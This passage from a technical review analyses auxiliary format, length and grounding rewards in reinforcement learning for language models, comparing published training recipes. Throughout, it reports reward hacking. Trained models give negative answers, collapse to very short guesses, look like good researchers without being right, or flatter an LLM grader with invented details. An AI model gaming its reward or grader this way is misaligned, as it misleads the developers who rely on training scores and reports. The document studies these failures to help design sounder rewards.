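Accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low accuracy at 0 to sparse rewards, because few programs give the right answer early in training and the model needs partial credit for code that at least runs. They attribute the decline at 0.5 to reward hacking, in which the model writes simple programs that are sure to run instead of working out the harder formulation.

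The first explanation is convincing. Raising the format weight from 0 to 0.2 added 22 solved problems out of 132, and even a weight of 0.05 added 14.

The second explanation fits the scores less well. The model solved 12 fewer easy problems at 0.5 than at 0.2 but only one fewer hard problem, although a model that avoids difficult reasoning should lose more of the hard ones. The rewards also don't strongly favor hacking. Suppose ambitious programs run 90% of the time and are right 50% of the time. With equal weights, a simple program that always runs would have to be right more than 40% of the time to get a higher reward. The exact location of the peak is uncertain, because the scores at 0.2 and 0.3 differ by only six problems.

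Gating this format reward on correctness would have made it useless. A program has to run before it can give the right answer, so every right answer would receive the bonus, and normalization would cancel it. The result should match that of a format weight of 0, which produced the least accurate of the five trained models.

A format reward probably helps early in training. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, the model trained on format alone matched the one trained on correctness for about 15 steps, then hardly improved, even after 100 steps. A developer could therefore drop the format reward once the model has learned the format.

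### Length rewards that depend on the problem

Since the safe weight depends on difficulty, some methods set the weight separately for each problem. ALP scales its length penalty by the problem's solve rate, so it penalizes long answers more on problems the model usually gets right. This resembles a soft gate, with only a small penalty on hard problems, but under GRPO a smaller penalty protects a failed group only if it is exactly zero.

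He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, let the sampled answers decide whether to reward shorter or longer reasoning. Their method, CARE, sorts the 16 answers to a problem by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

C + d × (length / maximum length),

where d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie.

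This rule is additive and applies to both right and wrong answers. But if all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, the two halves tie and d is 0. The length term then disappears from the groups in which normalization would have exaggerated it most.

The rule also discourages guessing. If a group contains quick guesses and careful solutions, the longer half will usually be more accurate, so d is +1 and the guesses lose reward for being short. This works only while the model still produces careful solutions, because comparing the two halves would be meaningless if every answer were a guess.

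The direction can be very noisy on hard problems. When only one answer in 16 is right, d depends entirely on which half that answer falls into, and the length term then applies to the 15 wrong answers too. He et al. recomputed d from random subsets of each group and concluded that the method isn't sensitive to group size, because subsets of eight matched the full group's result 92% to 95% of the time. But most of that agreement comes from ties, where d is zero. When the full group had a direction, subsets of eight found the same one only about 74% of the time, and subsets of four about 51%. The paper's figures also imply that d was nonzero in at most 27% of groups on the smallest model and about 20% on the larger ones.

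Another difficulty is that d measures only an association. A model that gets stuck often keeps writing, so wrong answers may be long because the attempt was failing. Shortening these attempts wouldn't make them right.

Even so, the results are good. He et al. trained three Qwen3 models and averaged their accuracy over MATH-500 and three recent competitions. Average token counts are in brackets.

| Model | GRPO, correctness only | ALP | CARE |
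|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2% (9,049) | 42.3% (9,862) | 43.8% (8,154) |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% (7,767) | 54.9% (7,389) | 57.4% (6,907) |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6% (8,371) | 58.8% (8,292) | 59.6% (7,707) |

ALP gave almost the same results as training on correctness alone, except that its answers were longer on the smallest model. CARE was more accurate and gave shorter answers on all three models. Halving CARE's length coefficient on the 1.7B model reduced accuracy to 42.2% and eliminated its token savings over GRPO. Scaling the length term by the size of the accuracy gap gave lower average accuracy and longer answers than using only the gap's sign.

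This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the direction, because it doesn't include a model trained with d fixed at −1. He et al. tracked such a run on Qwen3-4B. Answers first became shorter without losing accuracy, then grew longer again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. They conjecture that constant pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. With d fixed at +1, answers kept growing, and the later growth came with more repetition.

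### Starting the bonus late

A schedule varies the weight over time. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 without its length penalty at first, then turned the penalty on at a chosen point in the run and kept its strength constant. Moonshot delayed the penalty because it seemed to slow early training, which is a different concern from preventing a shortcut.

Delaying a brevity bonus also prevents a shortcut only if the model learns enough before the bonus begins. Suppose the bonus is ungated and worth 0.3, and a guess is right 10% of the time, so guessing earns an average of 0.4. If careful work is right 15% of the time when training starts, guessing earns far more. If accuracy on a problem has reached 60% by the time the bonus begins, careful work earns more on that problem. Where accuracy is still 15%, the delay has only postponed the incentive to guess.

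If the auxiliary reward has a large enough weight, no realistic improvement in accuracy will make honest answers score higher than negative ones. The 30-billion-parameter model that learned to give negative answers had matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of the run before it did so. At about 71% accuracy, honest answers have an average reward of roughly 0.75 under the plain sum, while negative answers average 1.04. Introducing the bonus late in training would have had the same result.

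A warm-up raises the bonus's weight gradually from zero, but under GRPO the bonus itself phases in gradually only on problems the model sometimes solves. In a group with no correct answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the bonus reaches practically full strength as soon as its weight is above zero. With a warm-up to 0.3 over 200 steps, this would happen almost immediately on problems the model never solves. Removing the division would make the warm-up gradual on every problem.

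### Reducing the weight when accuracy falls

Short-RL, another method for shortening reasoning, switches its length reward on and off according to accuracy instead of time. The reward is active only while the current batch's accuracy stays close to the best so far, so it stops if the model begins to give up accuracy for brevity.

The experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues described earlier is the closest evidence that such a trigger works. They weakened a gated bonus when recent accuracy dropped, which avoided the collapse seen in one of their runs with a constant bonus, but accuracy on the hardest problems still fell. Average accuracy over a batch can stay near its best while accuracy on hard problems falls, if the model improves on easy ones.

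The trigger also has to act early. Li, Woo and colleagues' adaptive weight shows what can happen otherwise, although it responds to the auxiliary property and not to accuracy. The weight starts at 0.5, and each step adds

0.05 × (0.5 − share of answers with the property).

If every answer is short, the weight falls by 0.025 per step and reaches zero in 20 steps. In the Qwen runs that was too late, because the models had already stopped writing real solutions. With the negative-answer bonus, the 4B model still gave negative answers 92% of the time at the end, even though the reward no longer favored them.

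The same rule worked much better on Llama-3.2-3B with the brevity bonus. Accuracy stayed above 60%, compared with less than 30% under the equally weighted sum and 65.7% under the gate. The comparison with the equally weighted sum nearly isolates the effect of the schedule, although the adaptive weight also started at half the fixed weight. The Llama model already had 50% accuracy before training, so it may still have been writing enough real solutions when the bonus disappeared. With the negative-answer bonus, its accuracy under the same rule ended at 8%.

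### Reducing the auxiliary reward to zero

Some developers use an auxiliary reward only to make the model try particular behaviors, and plan from the start to remove it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Ada-GRPO, which teaches a model to respond in four formats: a direct answer, short reasoning, code and long reasoning. Training on correctness alone tends to make the model use long reasoning instead of the other three, even on easy problems. Ada-GRPO therefore multiplies the reward for each correct answer by G/F, where G is the number of answers in the group and F is the number in the same format as that answer. If one answer in a group of eight is direct and seven use long reasoning, the factor is 8 for a correct direct answer and 8/7 for a correct long one.

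The rule is a gate, since wrong answers still earn nothing, but it can lower accuracy. Suppose long reasoning is right 60% of the time and direct answers 10%. In a large group, the two styles earn the same average reward when long answers are six times as common, so the model would settle near that mix, with an accuracy of 53% instead of 60%. Ada-GRPO avoids this by shrinking the factor to 1 along a cosine curve based on the fraction of training completed, so that by the end a rare style is rewarded only for correctness.

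Moonshot uses the same idea in Kimi K2.5 to teach the model to delegate parts of a task to other agents working in parallel. The model at first receives extra rewards for delegating, which Moonshot reduces to zero during training. While these rewards last, the model can earn them by launching agents needlessly, but afterwards its reward depends only on the result of the task. Isolating the effect of this schedule would require comparing it with a run that keeps the extra rewards and another that never has them.

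Reducing an auxiliary reward's weight to zero removes its independent optimum from the objective, which a small constant weight may not do. Under GRPO, though, the weight has to reach exactly zero, and the model must still be making real attempts at that point. This is plausible for a delegation reward, because a model that delegates parts of a task can still complete it. It is much less plausible for a brevity bonus that has already cut every answer to nine tokens.

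## Published recipes and reports from training runs

Developers building models for use choose milder auxiliary rewards than the artificial bonuses in some controlled experiments. Their technical reports show which reward rules they trust in an expensive training run, but they rarely train the same model twice with only the rule changed.

### What developers disclose

Laboratories differ in how much they disclose about their reward designs. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest visual reasoning models come from proprietary pipelines with undisclosed reward designs. It adds that Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3-VL models but not the reinforcement learning code or data. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published reward formulas for R1 and Kimi k1.5, but other leading laboratories may not use similar ones.

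The simplest published recipes add the rewards together. The reward for Vero, a family of open vision-language models from Princeton, is 80% accuracy and 20% format, minus a penalty for answers close to the length limit. *OmniSapiens* (Ong, Boughorbel et al., 2026) uses the same split, plus a length term, for a model that interprets social behavior. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) adds rewards for correctness, format and length, but its length reward peaks at a target length instead of favoring the shortest answer. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives one point for a right answer and one for format, as R1-Zero's reward did. It also requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, because a model could otherwise earn the format point with almost no text before its answer.

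Other developers reward a correct answer only if the response follows the required format. In *Magistral* (2025), which describes the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, a response in the wrong format gets 0 and is not graded further. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a format violation overrides the accuracy score for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. *FEVO* (2025), on a finance model, and *R3S* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, use similar rules.

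*Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) multiplies accuracy by a format score to train a model that answers questions from students preparing for Indian entrance exams. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives a malformed response a reward of −2 and any other response the quality of its answer times a length factor. The researchers added the length factor because answers had been getting longer without getting better.

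| Source | Date | Reward | Type of rule | Test described with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | April 2025 | 8/13 × accuracy score + 1/13 × repetition penalty; a format violation sets the accuracy score to −0.5 or −1 | Prerequisite | – |
| *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* | May 2025 | Answer quality × length factor; −2 if malformed | Prerequisite, then product | Earlier version without the length factor |
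| *Magistral* | June 2025 | 0 if malformed; otherwise 0.1 + 0.9C + 0.1 for consistent language − up to 0.1 for length | Prerequisite, then sum | Earlier runs without the language reward |
| *FEVO* | July 2025 | −2 if malformed, −1.5 if wrong, +2 if right; −0.5 for mixing languages | Prerequisite, then sum | – |
| *Train Long, Think Short* | August 2025 | Weighted correctness + length + format | Sum | Different weights in different settings |
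| Ong and colleagues | 2026 | 0.8 × task score + 0.2 × format + 0.75 × length term | Sum | – |
| *R3S* | February 2026 | 1 if right and well formed, 0.1 if only well formed, otherwise 0 | Prerequisite | – |
| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* | April 2026 | C + format | Sum | – |
| Sarch and colleagues | April 2026 | 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format − up to 1 for length | Sum | Different checkers, same format weight |
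| Rastogi and colleagues | May 2026 | Accuracy × format | Product | Early runs on accuracy alone |

The prerequisites use different reward values, but they are similar when rescaled so that a malformed response earns 0 and a correct, well-formed one earns 1. On that scale, a wrong but well-formed answer earns 0.1 in Magistral and R3S and 0.125 in FEVO. The accuracy scores for Geo-R1, the street-panorama model discussed earlier, also come to 0.1. This small reward lets the model learn the format from groups in which no answer is correct.

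It also means that a right answer in the wrong form gets a lower reward than a wrong answer in the right form. That hardly matters if the checker couldn't have read the right answer. But in R3S, "well formed" includes reasoning in the target language, so a right answer reasoned in English gets 0, while a wrong answer reasoned in the target language gets 0.1.

### A sum and a prerequisite, outcome by outcome

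The table compares Vero's sum with Magistral's prerequisite, leaving out the length and language terms for now.

| Outcome | Vero | Magistral |
|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 1 | 1 |
| Right, badly formatted | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 |

(The 0.8 assumes that the checker can still find the answer.)

Both recipes give some reward to a wrong answer in the right format. This doesn't encourage guessing, because careful answers can also earn the format reward, for example by using R1-Zero's tags.

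The length penalties are more of a concern. Both recipes borrow a penalty from DAPO that grows as an answer approaches the length limit, but it reaches at most 0.1 in Magistral, while in Vero it rises to 1 over the last 2,048 tokens. A right, well-formatted Vero answer that uses more than 80% of those tokens therefore earns less than a short, well-formatted wrong one. Suppose a long, careful answer ends just before the limit and is right 40% of the time, while a quick guess is right 10% of the time. Under Vero's formula, the careful answer earns an average of 0.2 + 0.32 − 1 = −0.48 and the guess earns 0.28. Under Magistral's, the averages are 0.36 and 0.19. Vero's penalty does little harm if answers rarely get that long.

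Magistral's reward can favor guessing over careful work on hard problems. An attempt that reaches the length limit before stating an answer fails the format check and gets 0. If careful work is right 20% of the time and otherwise hits the limit, it averages at most 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, including the language bonus. A guess that is right 5% of the time averages 0.1 for format, 0.1 for language and 0.045 for correctness, or 0.245 in total. Mistral avoided most such problems by filtering its data. It removed the easiest problems and those that a model never solved in 16 attempts, keeping about 38,000 of 699,000.

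The two recipes also differ in normalization. Vero divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels the format weight when every answer in the group is wrong. Mistral subtracts the group's mean and then divides by a standard deviation taken over many groups, so the language bonus stays small relative to correctness. For example, if one of eight wrong answers earns the bonus, its advantage before the division is 0.0875, compared with 0.7875 for a single right answer among wrong ones.

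Mistral says it drops groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. However, the condition it gives with its training objective only requires that two answers in a group have different total rewards. Under that condition, a group of all wrong answers would stay in training if only some of them earned the language bonus.

### Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Aryabhata 2

Microsoft's rule penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. A right answer earns 1 up to 25,600 tokens, then gradually less, down to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer scores −1 if it is extremely short. The score rises to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens and stays there. The rule resembles the cosine reward that Yeo and colleagues tested, but Microsoft's penalties are much smaller.

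The rule gives no reason to guess. A very short guess that is right with probability q averages 2q − 1. Careful work that is right with probability p, at a length between 3,702 and 25,600 tokens, averages 1.5p − 0.5. Guessing earns more only if

q > 0.25 + 0.75p,

which requires the guess to be more accurate than the careful work. If careful work is right 15% of the time, a guess would have to be right more than 36% of the time. The price is an incentive to pad, because a model with no idea how to solve a problem gains up to half a point by writing 3,702 tokens.

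A broken thinking block lowers the score to −1 even when the answer is right. A response that never finishes gets −0.5, the same as a long wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by working until it reaches the length limit. A response cut off mid-thinking breaks both rules, and the formula doesn't specify which penalty applies. These violations were probably rare, because Microsoft had already trained the model on more than 1.4 million examples in the required format, and it learned to use the thinking tags very early in that stage.

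In early training runs that rewarded only accuracy, Aryabhata 2 often finished its reasoning and gave a correct answer with hardly any explanation, which is no use to a student. Rastogi and colleagues therefore added a format reward that scores the explanation, the part of the output that the student reads. The score is 0 if the explanation has fewer than 100 characters and rises in steps to 1 at 500. They multiply this score by a second factor, which is 1 if the explanation makes up 30% to 70% of the output and smaller otherwise.

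A wrong answer always gets 0, but multiplying correctness by the length and proportion scores can also remove most of the reward for a right answer. With 5,000 characters of reasoning and a 300-character explanation, the length score is 0.8 and the proportion score is 0.19, so a right answer gets 0.15. A model that writes this way and is right 80% of the time averages 0.12, while one that reasons briefly, writes an explanation of the proper length and is right only 20% of the time averages 0.20. The product works like a soft AND rule and has the same danger if the model rarely produces answers that are both right and well explained.

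The training schedule reduces this danger. The first 300 steps used easy questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all four attempts. When every answer is right, only the format score varies, so the model can learn the layout at little risk to accuracy. About 5,000 steps on harder questions followed. Aryabhata 2 ended up more accurate on the entrance exams than its starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, while using up to 64% fewer tokens. The shorter outputs are as expected from the proportion score, since a model can raise it by cutting its reasoning. The accuracy gain reflects the whole recipe, including a curriculum drawn from more than a million checked questions.

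### A search agent that switched from a sum to a gate

Verma, whose normalization experiments came up earlier, gives the most detailed account of replacing a sum. His agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers questions by searching a text collection. He measured correctness by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference. The first reward was

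F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions.

Grounding measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The penalties cover the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

| Step | Training score | Held-out accuracy | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, roughly one search per question |
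| 1,302 | Collapse | Bad | Answers too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapse again | Bad | After doubling the length limit |

According to Verma, the agent learned to look like a good researcher because that was easier than being right. He also writes that it learned to search a lot, but his figure of about one search per question contradicts this. The reward formula also encourages fewer searches, through its cost and redundancy penalties. An agent that runs one search and repeats what it finds earns a high grounding score with almost no penalty.

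The replacement keeps the same extra terms but multiplies them by a factor that depends on F1:

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to a yes-or-no gate because it keeps the reward differentiable. That can't be why it helps, since GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward and uses only its value for each sampled answer. It helps instead by giving a nearly right answer some credit for good behavior. The gate also applies to the penalties, so a completely wrong answer gets no extra penalty however many searches the agent ran. This is tolerable and may even be useful, because it doesn't discourage the agent from searching on questions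 it finds hard.

Verma says the gate ended the reward hacking, but his follow-up tests support a weaker conclusion. When he removed the gate again, the run did worse but didn't collapse, and he concludes that gating improves the quality of training but isn't needed to prevent collapse. The run trained on F1 alone, with no behavioral terms, collapsed after making large numbers of pointless searches. So the extra rewards helped this agent. Verma suggests that several different rewards rarely stop varying at the same time, which leaves the model something to learn from.

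The size of the gate's benefit is also uncertain. Two later evaluations of Verma's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hasn't been able to reconcile them. That gap is larger than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9% that he attributes to hacking. The drop is still a warning sign, because the training score was rising as accuracy fell.

### When an empty page beats half a page

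*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that converts images of document pages into text. The task has no single right answer, so the reward is a weighted sum of 34 terms, 12 of which are penalties. The terms cover properties such as accurate text, correctly placed table cells and chart values.

A model can fail at this task by stopping early. Rangapur and colleagues warn that a penalty for short output can give an empty page a higher reward than half a page, though they don't show the calculation. For this to happen, the half page's penalties must exceed the empty page's by more than the credit the half page earns for its text. Penalties for errors in the output could cause this, because an empty page contains no errors. The team found a similar problem with tables, where penalizing only unfinished tables would have penalized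 a model less for leaving out a table than for cutting it short.

They therefore multiply the content scores by a factor between 0.3 and 1 when the output is too short, so a short output keeps at least 30% of its content credit. If the full page has 3,000 characters, an output of 1,500 keeps 97% of the credit and one of 750 keeps 53%. This reverses a correctness gate, because length determines how much of the task reward counts.

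Before training, the team also scores constructed answers with every reward term. An early version of the reward gave a middling score whenever a term had nothing to compare, so an empty answer earned a quarter of the total reward. A check on reading order had a similar flaw, because an empty list is always in order. Both are cases of auxiliary-only success, and the team found them without training a model. Scoring an empty answer and a few careless ones takes so little effort that every developer should do it.

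OCRia-1 also provides evidence against normalizing each reward separately, at least when some of the rewards are penalties. In one run with this normalization, the model removed formatting from its output to avoid the formatting penalty. Its formatting score collapsed, and the overall score fell too. Most of the penalties are 0 for nearly every output. If seven outputs in a group have a penalty of 0 and the eighth has one of 0.02, normalization gives the eighth −2.65, just as if its penalty had been 1. A penalty meant to prevent rare errors then influences training as much as the scores it is supposed to protect.

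In another run, which used an ordinary weighted sum, the formatting term became the largest influence on the ranking of outputs within ten steps, and table scores got worse. The final model uses hand-tuned weights, and training automatically reduces the weight of any group of terms that has nearly stopped varying.

### TRACE and Vero: shortcuts in rewards for quality

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, score the structure of an argument. A small classifier labels each sentence of the reasoning as a claim, evidence, a qualification and so on, and the score rises when the labels form sensible combinations and sequences. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and tried three combinations:

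| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| Structure | Reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence |
| Structure + length | Well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant |
| 2 × correctness + structure + length | Neither shortcut persisted |

The shortcuts appeared only in the runs without a correctness reward. TRACE is therefore evidence that a structure score can't replace correctness, and mildly favorable evidence for adding the two. With all three rewards, accuracy reached 84.7%, compared with 77.9% for correctness and length and 74.8% before training. (Kim and Yang describe the middle run as an accuracy-only baseline in places, but it included the length reward.)

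Some arithmetic suggests why adding the rewards was safe here. The length reward approaches 1 as the reasoning grows and is 0.92 at 40 sentences, so nonsense of that length with a perfect structure score would earn about 1.92. Honest reasoning of the same length with a structure score of 0.6, about what DeepSeek-R1 gets on these problems, would average 1.52 plus twice its accuracy, or 3.02 at 75% accuracy. The nonsense would earn more on problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time, but grade-school mathematics contains few of those for a model that starts at 75%.

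In Vero, the model exploited the accuracy reward itself. For open-ended questions, such as describing an image, a second language model grades the response. In early runs, the trained model praised its own thoroughness and invented precise details, such as a 15-pixel gap between two fields in a screenshot. Sarch and colleagues report that telling the grader to give the lowest score to any response containing self-evaluation was enough to stop this. A correctness gate would not have helped, because the grader was accepting these responses.

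They also replaced their task-specific checkers with a single standard mathematics checker, and average performance fell from 57.2 to 51.8 points. The drop came mostly from captioning and instruction following, where the score fell from 70.6 to 34.3. For a model with such varied tasks, choosing a suitable checker probably matters more than choosing between format weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

### How far a working recipe can be trusted

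When a model trains well under a given reward, the result is evidence for the whole recipe rather than the reward alone. Mistral also changed the normalization, removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and filtered its training problems heavily. Rangapur and colleagues credit their results mainly to careful data selection. Verma raised a limit on the number of turns and gained about 15 percentage points on questions that need several searches, more than from any change to the reward.

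The additive recipes also had favorable conditions. Their format rules are easy to follow and don't compete with correctness, and most of the format weights are small. The starting models could usually solve many of the problems already. Vero shows that careful preparation isn't always necessary, since the same reward added 12.9 points to the score of a Qwen3.5 model that had only been pretrained. But that model already averaged about 60 points, so it was far from the situation where every answer in a group is wrong.

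Short training runs can also hide problems. The collapse of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, described earlier, came only late in training. Microsoft reports significant gains for Phi-4-reasoning-plus after about 100 steps of 64 problems each, or 6,400 problems in total.

These reports are also subject to publication bias. Verma remarks that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked. Developers who do describe a failure usually have a fix to offer, and those who abandon a reward after a bad week have little reason to write it up. If Verma had stopped at step 500, when accuracy was 26.8% and the training score was rising, his summed reward would have looked like another additive recipe that works.
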